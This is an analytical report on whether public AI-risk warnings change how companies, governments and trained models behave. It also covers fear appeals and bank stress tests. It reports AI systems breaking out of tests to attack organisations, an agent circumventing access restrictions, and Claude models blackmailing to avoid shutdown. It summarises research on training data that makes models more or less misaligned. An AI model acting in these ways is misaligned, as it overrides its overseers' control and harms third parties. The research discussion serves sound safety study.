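Critics of the scenario take Vice President Vance's reaction as proof that it failed, because its most powerful reader had considered a pause and seen it mainly as a way to lose to China. They blame the plot, which spends so much time on the Chinese threat that safety and American victory appear to be the same goal. Defenders are encouraged that Vance did not simply dismiss a pause. They add that American officials had worried about competition with China for more than a decade, so he already had that concern when he read the scenario.

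The dates support the defenders on that last point. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance had warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, so he did not learn about the race from the scenario. We cannot judge from one hesitant answer whether the scenario made him more open to a pause, since nobody had asked him the same question before he read it. He seems to have missed or rejected one of its main points, which is that in the better ending the United States benefits from slowing down even though China does not slow down.

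### How Chinese media retold it

Chinese retellings of AI 2027 often omitted or softened the parts about China. Within a day of the scenario's release, a technology outlet published an article about it that also ran on Sina Finance, a popular financial site, and The Paper, a large news site. The article's timeline included the arrival of superhuman AI but nothing about China. Other retellings left out or toned down the theft of American models and the role of DeepCent, the scenario's fictional Chinese AI company. One account on the video site Bilibili posted part of a long podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. The excerpt ended before they discussed the race with China and AI systems that turn against their makers.

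A person who saw only these versions could not have concluded that America was racing China, so had no new reason to race back. But some cuts also removed the argument for restraint. The podcast excerpt covered how AI might speed up its own development but left out the danger of losing control of AI.

Some readers went to the original, which remained accessible in China. A thread about it on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had more than 155,000 views. Many commenters objected that the scenario was hostile to China, and a few wanted their government to take a harder line towards the United States. Critics of race framing had feared this reaction. However, forum commenters do not set Chinese AI policy, and some dismissed the scenario as science fiction or an attempt to influence Washington.

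The cuts are also weak evidence of what the government thought. Writers may have removed sensitive passages to protect their accounts, and editors may have done so without being told to. Chinese officials could read the English text, so cuts to the public version would not have stopped them from reacting.

### The companies in 2026

In 2026 the companies began to discuss the coordination problem openly. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it withdrew that promise, partly because of its rivals' behaviour. Semafor reported that Anthropic's new safety policy would no longer require a pause if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

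The new condition is weaker than ordinary conditional cooperation, which would let a group of companies all stop together. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead offers its rivals nothing in return for slowing down. If every company adopted the same condition, at most one of them would have to pause, and in a close race none would. But this does not show that publishing anything about the race led to the change, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google and could have worked out its position without reading any warnings.

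Most of the calls to act together came in the second half of the year. In July, AI company employees issued a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter like this doesn't bind employers, but it can change what they expect of each other. An executive who learns that a competitor's staff want a slower pace has some reason to think the competitor might accept one.

The same month, Kokotajlo and five colleagues proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, with a slowdown that the United States and China could verify and much more openness from AI companies, according to Axios' *First look*. Many readers had not found this recommendation in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". In an essay on 10 August, Zuckerberg instead stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate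 American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. ANI also reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right.

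In February, Anthropic cited its competitors when it withdrew a promise. In September, it made a new promise first, and its closest competitor said it would do the same. This is the best evidence from 2026 that publicly describing the coordination problem can encourage competitors to cooperate. But Altman matched only the step that slows a company down least, and he agreed with the rest without committing to it. Anthropic itself released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. Evaluators inside the companies could still make a later agreement on pace more credible, because they could tell each company whether the others were keeping to it.

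Zuckerberg was less receptive. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent if you think each company can judge its own risks, but it doesn't address the case of a company that wants to wait and fears that its competitors won't.

By 14 September, President Trump had rejected calls for regulation outright, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In remarks from that month quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. Trump saw rivals as a reason to keep going, but he had held this view long before Amodei's essay. He had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

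Trump nevertheless agreed to two forms of cooperation in September. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary White House accord. Each company agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord does not set a pace for AI development, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The proposals that advanced in September were those each side could accept without slowing down.

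### The incidents

This account of 2026 leaves out the events that probably influenced the companies most. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

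Both companies paused some of their work afterwards. In August OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models had access to tools, and it shelved a model it had planned to release in October. These were real delays, whereas the companies' replies to Amodei were mostly promises. They also show that a company can pause work on its own during a race if it is frightened enough of its own system.

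The timing makes the warnings' effect very hard to measure. Amodei's essay appeared two months after the Hugging Face attack and eight days before OpenAI's next incident. By September, executives had learned that their systems were more dangerous than they had thought, and were also hearing that nobody could safely slow down alone. Either could have made them more willing to cooperate. The attack may also have prompted some of the calls for cooperation, in which case the essay and the companies' agreement with it could both have resulted from the attack.

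Incidents also change companies' incentives in ways a warning does not. A Senate investigation of OpenAI followed the Hugging Face breach, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the main AI companies. A company that expects lawsuits and new laws has its own reasons to call for outside evaluators.

Anthropic changed its policy in February, before any of these incidents, so they cannot explain the change. That makes the change easier to interpret than the events of September, but it is only one decision, and the public record does not show which competitors' actions Anthropic had in mind.

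### What could separate the causes

Internal documents could settle some of this, and the investigators may be able to obtain them. Dated drafts of Anthropic's February policy would show whether its staff were responding to a competitor's release, a published claim about the race, or something else. If OpenAI had already planned to admit outside evaluators before 12 September, Amodei's essay had little influence on Altman's promise. If OpenAI's managers first discussed admitting them the day after, the essay probably mattered. Minutes of the meetings where the August pauses were decided would show whether anyone objected that competitors would catch up, and how others answered.

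Researchers could also compare companies, since everyone in the industry could read Amodei's essay but only some companies had suffered a serious incident of their own. If the incidents caused most of the slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic should have slowed down more than companies with no comparable incident, whereas if the essay caused most of it, the other companies should have slowed down too. The comparison would be rough, because every company also learned something from the Hugging Face attack. Researchers could also look at Chinese developers, who could follow the same debate without facing the American investigations.

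An experiment could isolate the effect of wording. In one small pilot, 42 people from an online group interested in AI risk estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. About half first imagined being president and decided whether to attack China as it prepared to hand control of its armed forces to a rapidly improving AI. This group gave higher estimates than the others for all four kinds of cooperation, including 19% rather than 13% for a joint pause in AI development. The combined difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.040).

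The pilot is far too small to rely on, and it measured opinions about a distant future among people who already followed the subject. Participants who read about the crisis became more hopeful about cooperation, but 38% of them also chose to attack. Researchers could learn more by recruiting officials or company staff and giving one group a description of the race, a second group the same description with a proposal for stopping together, and a third group neither. They would then ask participants to make a decision in which they had something to lose, such as whether to delay a product while a competitor faced the same choice.

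## Whether AI systems learn bad behaviour from writing about AI risk

A published warning about AI could make the danger it describes more likely even if it influences no executives or officials. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of public text. That text includes research papers, news stories and novels in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that has learned to predict such text might behave like those AI systems when it works as an assistant.

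Strictly speaking, this is not a reflexive effect, because no person has to learn of the claim. It also differs from an information hazard because the text need not be true, so a novel about a murderous computer could have the same influence as an accurate report.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner (2025) urged AI companies to test whether models learn bad behaviour from writing about AI risk, and to fix the problem if the tests confirmed it. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He noted that much of models' misbehaviour closely matches what people had already described online. The models may have learned from those descriptions, or the writers may just have predicted the behaviour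 well.

### The controlled study

Developers usually train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. *Midtraining* continues this with a smaller amount of higher-quality text. In *post-training*, developers use example conversations and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. Post-training cannot cover every situation, and in situations it doesn't cover, the model may rely on what it learned from the earlier text.

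Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of whether text about AI has this effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, and only the text about AI varied. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the team filtered out most text about AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, using a list of blocked terms. For the rest, they added synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a temptation and either resists it or gives in. These documents made up about 1% of the text when the team added them throughout training.

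The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, so random guessing would give 50%. For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

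| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
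| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |

Documents about good behaviour had a large effect, and most of it remained after post-training. When the team also told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for the model trained with these documents throughout and 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the effects of post-training may not last. In a forum post about the study, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, the team reported that further training on harmless material moved models back towards their rates before post-training.

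The results for bad behaviour are harder to interpret. Adding these documents throughout training raised the rate by only six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The documents did lasting damage only when the team added them late. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

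Public writing about AI risk is normally scattered through the pretraining text, so the less alarming result is probably more relevant. However, a developer that chose long, careful risk reports for midtraining because of their quality could unintentionally concentrate them near the end.

### From synthetic documents to ordinary reports

The experiment used far more text than anyone writing risk reports could produce. A report of 50,000 words comes to about 65,000 tokens, so the bad-behaviour documents added throughout training were as long as about 85,000 such reports. The team had also written these documents to match the test questions.

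The first two rows of the table give the closest test of ordinary writing, because they compare models trained with and without real web text about AI. Removing that text lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points before post-training but only 4 points afterwards. The difference after post-training was 10 points when the team told the models that they were AI assistants. The removed text mixed risk reports with films, product news and everything else about AI, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the reports.

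Some of the difference may come from position bias rather than bad examples. The model trained on ordinary text was the most likely to choose an answer because of its position. The team asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. A strong position bias could therefore have raised the ordinary model's score towards 50% even if it had learned no bad behaviour. This would not explain the rates of 68% and 74% in the last row, which are well above chance.

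Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Their models were also too weak for tests in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, and staying honest during a week of unsupervised work is much harder than choosing the right answer to a question about deception.

### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its commercial models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about good behaviour, a second on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the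 gaps were smaller.

In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither kind. All three had about the same average score on tests in which the models acted as agents. OpenAI speculates that any text about AI misbehaviour, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent and so help a model learn from later training. If so, a risk report could slightly improve a model's behaviour.

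Two months later, Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about tests in which some of its models had blackmailed an engineer at a fictional company to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had done so in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the behaviour came largely from pretraining and that safety training had failed to remove it. That training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model was falling back on what it had learned about AI characters in general.

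Anthropic was blunter in public. The Gulf News article *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as tracing Claude's blackmail threats to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The published evidence supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AI systems. But they did not train a model without the evil-AI stories to see whether it would still blackmail people. Training on conversations in which *people* ask for advice about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in similar tests to nearly zero. Those conversations included no stories about AI, so the success of the stories about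 admirable AI does not prove that evil-AI stories caused the blackmail. The model could also have learned to use a compromising email for blackmail from novels and news about human blackmailers.

The OpenAI and Anthropic results may differ partly because the companies followed their documents with different training. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, and the improvement lasted. OpenAI then trained its models on reasoning problems, which did not particularly reinforce any habits they had picked up from the documents.

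*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) shows how easily later examples can override what a model learned from documents. In the study, models of up to 110 billion parameters chose crews for fictional trading ships. One model was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive to the one in each model's documents cut these figures to 13% and 46%. The first model could still recite and endorse the charter in conversation.

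If a few examples can erase a motive that a model learned from millions of words, adding good documents is a less promising way to make models safe. But a few examples should also be able to erase a bad motive learned from risk reports. Developers have to know which examples to provide, though, and the blackmail tests exposed a situation that Anthropic's examples had missed.

It is also unsettled whether such documents need to appear throughout pretraining or only near the end. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short reflections on values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models that saw the reflections from the start chose better in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that saw them only near the end. The gap grew from about 4 points to 19 when the team used a larger model and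 more text. Tice and colleagues had found that adding documents late in training gave most of the benefit, but they used a different kind of text and a different test.

### Whether the behaviour would arise anyway

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has an obvious interest in this question. Its post *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does, and that its influence will grow because companies increasingly train models by rewarding success at hard tasks. Such training may teach a model to treat rules as obstacles and to seek power, whether or not its training data included stories about robots. The post's example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after being told not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent tried to get around the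 block and then to persuade users to make the edit.

On this view, dangerous behaviour is *overdetermined*, meaning that other causes would produce it even without the writing, just as an insolvent bank can fail without a rumour. Writing about AI risk could still make the behaviour appear sooner. Training by reward can only strengthen behaviour a model already shows occasionally, and a model that has learned about a trick from its training text may try it sooner. Without that text, the model could still discover the trick by trial and error if the trick earned reward.

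Even a small change in timing could matter. If models begin deceiving their developers a year earlier, the developers have a year less to prepare, but the deception is also easier to catch because the models are weaker.

The post cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment as evidence that later training usually overrides what a model learned in pretraining. Models cheated more on a difficult task after training on fake documents that described Claude as a habitual cheat, but any post-training that addressed behaviour sharply reduced this tendency. The post also offers Claude 4 as an example of a model that acts like a helpful assistant and not like the Terminator. This example looks weaker now, because Anthropic later blamed pretraining for the blackmail by Claude 4 models. One commenter had objected that a model might fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training had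 not covered.

Researchers could test the objection directly by pretraining two models, one with text about AI misbehaviour and one without it, and then rewarding both for success at the same difficult tasks. If both learned to cheat equally fast, the text would have made no difference. If the model trained without the text learned to cheat more slowly but caught up, the text would only have made the cheating start sooner. Tice and colleagues did not use this kind of reward training, so their results cannot show whether the objection is right.

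### Writing less, filtering and adding good examples

Asking people to write less about AI risk would burden writers and their readers, including the officials who need to know about the danger. The AI Futures Project replies that a single scenario is a tiny part of the text used for training. That is a good reason for one author to publish, but all such writing together could still do harm. A more serious problem with the request is that existing books and films would remain even if everyone stopped writing, and developers can remove text from their own training data without asking anyone to write less.

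Filtering the pretraining text puts the burden on developers. In the study by Tice and colleagues, it lowered the average score on seven standard tests of general ability only slightly, from 49% to 48%. But the list of blocked terms flagged more than 9% of the text, and the resulting model learned little about how an AI system should behave. Its answers to personality questions were closer to random.

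A model that knew nothing about AI risk would be a poor assistant to safety researchers. It might not recognise deception when checking another model's work, or understand why a developer had forbidden a seemingly harmless action. A reader of the forum post on *Alignment Pretraining* worried that filtering writing about AI risk out of training data could even cause some misalignment. A model with web access can also find the filtered material later. The case is stronger for removing narrower material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model evade that monitoring.

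Adding accounts of good behaviour also costs developers money and may reduce performance. Average scores on the seven tests fell by 2 to 4 points. But the model still learns about the danger. Many of the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues described an AI system considering a harmful action and explained why it chose another. Minder and colleagues likewise left harmful documents in the training text and attached reflections to them. Harmful answers were harder to elicit from their models than from one trained on filtered text.

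It is unclear what kind of account works best. Tice and colleagues had little success with fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, whereas Anthropic's stories helped. Developers could also mistake better test scores for better behaviour, because documents about AI safety may help a model recognise when it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods are no substitute for rewarding the right behaviour, and they do not claim that good documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

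## How wording, timing and disclosure alter the effect

Once an assessment is public, nobody can keep rivals and officials from reading it, though developers can filter it out of the text given to a language model. Before publishing, someone with an accurate and alarming assessment can still decide how frightening to make it, whether to give separate forecasts for different policies, what help to announce with it, and who should see it first. The best evidence on these choices comes from health campaigns, climate research and banking.

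### How frightening to make it

Psychologists use the term *fear appeal* for a message that describes the harm people will suffer if they ignore its advice, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 participants and found that, on average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, meaning that the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Critics have long argued that these messages make people look away or become defensive.

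Many researchers believe that a frightening message needs an *efficacy statement*, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work. Some predict that a message without one will backfire, and others only that it will have less effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support only for the second prediction. In one of the studies they pooled, by Wong and Cappella, a more threatening antismoking message did not shift intentions among the 277 people who got little assurance about quitting, but shifted them by 0.81 standard deviations among the 278 who got more. In a smaller study of exercise, however, the threat worked best on people who had received no efficacy statement.

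Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, and fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there were no known circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That conclusion is about averages, and individual studies have found harmful effects. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

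There is also much better evidence about what people think than about what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

Most of these messages asked people to protect themselves by doing something they could do alone. A smoker who quits benefits even if nobody else does. But it would be dishonest to tell a company in a race that pausing alone will remove the danger. If the companies are in an assurance game, an honest efficacy statement must describe what they could do together, for example that five companies could remove most of the risk by adopting the same test, and that four would adopt it if the fifth did. The result for one-time actions suggests asking companies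 to sign an agreement with inspections, rather than to renew their restraint every month. However, nobody has shown that findings about smokers and patients apply to company boards.

### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of message about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One kind used "doom and gloom" descriptions of the consequences to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone answered questions about climate policies and said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. They could then do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

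| Outcome | Effect of gloomy messages | Most effective message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willingness to share the tip | up 12.1% | gloomy messages |
| Support for climate policies | no average loss, but lower among people with low to moderate belief in climate change | writing a letter to a future generation (up 2.6%) |
| Trees planted | down | none beat the control text |

The gloomy messages did best on sharing, the outcome that took participants the least effort. Someone who judged a report by how widely people shared it would choose the most frightening version, and might never notice that it made readers less willing to do anything difficult.

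The messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to get through, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some messages still reduced planting, but several others appeared to increase it. The researchers also suggest that vivid descriptions of an enormous problem may make planting a few trees seem pointless. That would fit the research on efficacy statements, but the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

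Tiredness less easily explains why doubters' support for policy fell, because the policy questions took little effort to answer. Publishing a warning about a disputed danger may put off the people who most need persuading.

Another of the 11 messages told participants how many people in their country considered climate change an emergency. It had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share, although it appeared to increase tree planting after the adjustment for time. These results give little support to the idea that people will cooperate more once they learn how many others are willing to. The American donation experiment found a modest benefit from similar information, but it gave people a more direct way to act on what they learned.

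### Attaching conditions

A publisher can also issue a conditional forecast for each of several policies. These forecasts stay accurate even when readers' reactions would make any single figure wrong, and officials can use them to see how much their decision matters. A single forecast of a 30% risk could describe a danger that regulation would cut to 5%, or one that it would barely change.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that conditional forecasts might also clear up some disagreements about AI. People who have studied its risks for years still give very different probabilities of disaster. Some may be assuming, without saying so, that governments will regulate AI strictly, and others that they won't. If everyone gave a separate probability of disaster for each case, they might find that they disagree mainly about how likely strict regulation is.

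The same post suggests a reason climate scientists often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. A forecast that accounted for future climate policies would be less alarming, and could weaken the public pressure that produces those policies. With conditional forecasts, a scientist could give an alarming forecast for the present course and a hopeful one for a better course without contradiction.

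Research on fear appeals is some evidence against Schubert's worry that an "if nothing is done" warning moves people less than a flat prediction. Fear appeals are also conditional, and on average they have some effect. But this evidence may not apply to disaster warnings, because a smoker can easily imagine continuing to smoke, whereas few people can imagine a government doing nothing at all about a disaster. A fair test would give one group a flat forecast and another a pair of conditional forecasts, then compare what the groups did.

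Readers also tend to overlook the assumptions behind a risk estimate. Climate researchers use a scenario called RCP8.5, in which very high emissions warm the planet by nearly 5°C by 2100. Its designers meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but many later papers and news stories presented it as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because policies already in place were projected to lead to about 3°C of warming.

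Stating the condition precisely is harder than it looks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is severe and an 80% chance that it is mild. Government action halves the risk of disaster in both cases, from 60% to 30% if the danger is severe and from 4% to 2% if it is mild. Officials will learn more before they decide, so they will act 90% of the time if the danger is severe and 10% of the time if it is mild.

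A forecaster will find that disaster happens in 21% of cases where the government acts and in under 6% of cases where it does not, because the government mostly acts when the danger is severe. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares them will conclude that government action makes disaster almost four times as likely. Action actually lowers the risk, which would be about 8% if the government were made to act in every case and about 15% if it were always prevented from acting. A conditional forecast should therefore estimate the effect of *causing* the action.

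The number of conditions also grows quickly. If each of five companies can either pause or continue, there are 32 combinations, and a report that gave a figure for each would be hard to read. The forecaster has to pick a few, and that choice influences what readers think is possible. For example, a report that compares only "we race" with "we pause while they race" leaves out the case in which everyone pauses.

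Most conditional forecasts are also never tested, because only one of the policies they consider is carried out. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, a speculative proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, recommend wording forecasts conditionally and presenting several scenarios side by side to keep gloomy predictions from becoming self-fulfilling. They acknowledge that no fact will ever settle some claims about what might have been. They suggest scoring such forecasts provisionally, for instance by comparing them with other people's, but this could reward forecasters for agreeing with each other.

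Conditional forecasts separate the estimate of the danger from the estimate of what people will do about it, but publishing the second estimate can still change what people do. Readers will want to know which condition will hold, such as whether the companies will pause. Answering that requires an ordinary forecast, and the companies will react to it.

### The bank stress tests of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks could survive the recession, and many suspected the worst. Bank supervisors normally kept their findings about individual banks secret, but the government decided to test 19 of the largest banks against a deeper recession than economists expected, and to publish the results. Naming the weak banks risked starting runs on them.

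On 7 May the Federal Reserve published each bank's estimated losses, broken down by type of loan, and any extra capital it would need. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors lose anything. The 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over two years in the bad scenario. Ten of them needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America.

The government had already said that banks that fell short would have six months to raise the money from private investors, and that the Treasury would supply capital to any that couldn't. Investors who read that a bank was short of capital therefore also knew that it would get some. Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley began selling billions of dollars of new shares within a day. Nine of the ten banks met their targets by the November deadline, and none used the fund the Treasury had set up for them. The tenth,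 the car lender GMAC, got more public money through a separate programme.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino studied share prices around the announcement in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010). They found that investors had largely worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. The published figures therefore gave investors new information, which they used to distinguish between banks instead of selling shares in all of them.

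Timing seems to have mattered too. When the Treasury announced the tests on 10 February without explaining the details, the stock market fell by almost 5% in a day. Two weeks later, the Treasury set out the terms for providing capital, and in April the Federal Reserve explained its methods, before anyone saw the results. However, bank shares had been recovering since early March, and the Federal Reserve had greatly expanded its bond purchases that month, so the tests cannot be the only reason confidence returned.

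The following year, European regulators tested 91 banks, failed only seven, and found a total shortfall of just €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but four months later Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Publishing the results did little for confidence when investors doubted the tests and did not know who would pay for the banks that failed.

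A similar sequence could help with other alarming assessments. A regulator who learns that half an industry ignores a safety rule could arrange inspections first, then publish the figure together with the date they begin. Firms that still comply would then learn both that their rivals have been breaking the rule and that violators will soon face penalties.

### When disclosure destroys insurance

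In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner examine when a regulator should publish what it knows about banks. Their answer depends on the *Hirshleifer effect*, in which revealing information prevents people from sharing risks. For example, if a forecaster could say exactly which houses would burn down next year, their owners could no longer buy insurance, even though all the homeowners would have been glad to share the risk before the forecast.

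A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this applies to banks. Ten banks each need 100 in cash to survive, and each has one asset to sell, worth 120 at a strong bank and 80 at a weak one. The regulator knows which banks are strong, but the buyers and the banks do not, so buyers pay the average value of the assets on offer. The table shows how many banks survive.

| What the regulator publishes | Good times (six strong, four weak) | Bad times (four strong, six weak) |
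| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Every bank's result | 6 | 4 |
| The names of two weak banks | 8 | 8 |

In good times, the average asset is worth 104, so all ten banks can sell their assets for enough to survive if the regulator publishes nothing. If it published every result, the four weak banks would fail. In bad times, the average is only 96, and all ten fail if the regulator publishes nothing. Publishing every result saves the four strong banks, but naming only two of the weak ones saves eight, because the remaining assets are worth 100 on average, which is just enough for those banks to survive.

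Goldstein and Leitner reach a similar conclusion. Disclosure does harm when confidence is high enough for banks to share risks without it, but some disclosure is necessary when the market would otherwise break down. Even then, the regulator may do best to publish only part of what it knows. The best disclosure rule can be more complicated if banks know their own condition, because a strong bank may refuse to sell its assets at the average price.

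Partial disclosure works only if buyers trust the regulator to follow its rule. In bad times, a regulator might be tempted to name one weak bank instead of two and hope to save nine. The remaining assets would then be worth less than 98 on average. If buyers knew this, they would pay too little to save any bank. Otherwise they would overpay and distrust the next list.

The example also shows why the American government could publish so much. If a public fund gives each weak bank the 20 it lacks, the regulator can publish every result and all ten survive. Goldstein and Leitner's argument for withholding results is strongest when no such help is available.

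The case for withholding results applies mainly to risks that people gain by sharing. Keeping a weak bank's result secret lets stronger banks in effect insure it, at a price that informed buyers accept. The neighbours of an unsafe chemical plant get no such insurance from secrecy, and it leaves them exposed to a danger they might have avoided.

### Candour and restricted circulation

People who live below a weak dam can move, buy insurance or vote for repairs only if they know it is weak. This is the argument from informed consent, and it is strongest when the people who bear a risk are not the people who create it. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to forecasting in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*. They note that people affected by forecasts have rarely been asked to accept the risks, and that forecasters have mostly assumed their consent.

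Researchers interviewed 21 forecasters from universities, health care, humanitarian aid, business and other fields. Most of the harms they described came from forecasts that were wrong or that readers had misunderstood, but some feared the effects of accurate ones. A forecast of where refugees will gather helps aid agencies, but an armed group can also use it to decide where to attack. Forecasts of migration or protest may lead governments to suppress people in advance. One forecaster worried about being accused of causing an event by predicting it. The researchers add that an accurate forecast of a recession can make it start sooner, because households and companies respond by cutting their spending.

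The researchers chose forecasters who could say a lot about the subject, so the interviews show what experienced people worry about, not how often those worries come true. One forecaster wanted to control access, saying that published forecasts "shouldn't just be consumed by anyone for any reason". Publishers could also release less detail. For example, an aid agency could announce that 40,000 people will probably cross a border in March, but give the location of each camp only to the organisations supplying it.

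Disclosure also makes mistakes easier to find. In a version of their policing example, King and Mertens imagine two captains who don't know that a software fault has made their crime forecasts random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted locations, so the forecasts seem accurate. The other changes only which officers go there, not how many, and soon notices that the forecasts are useless. If only the people who act on an assessment can see it, they may make it come true without realising it was wrong. Outside readers are more likely to find the error.

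A secret assessment can leak, and people who learn that officials knew of a danger and said nothing have good reason to doubt the next reassurance. A short delay with a fixed end can avoid much of the harm of both secrecy and immediate publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The deadline limits how long users go without knowing about the flaw and gives the maker a reason to fix it quickly.

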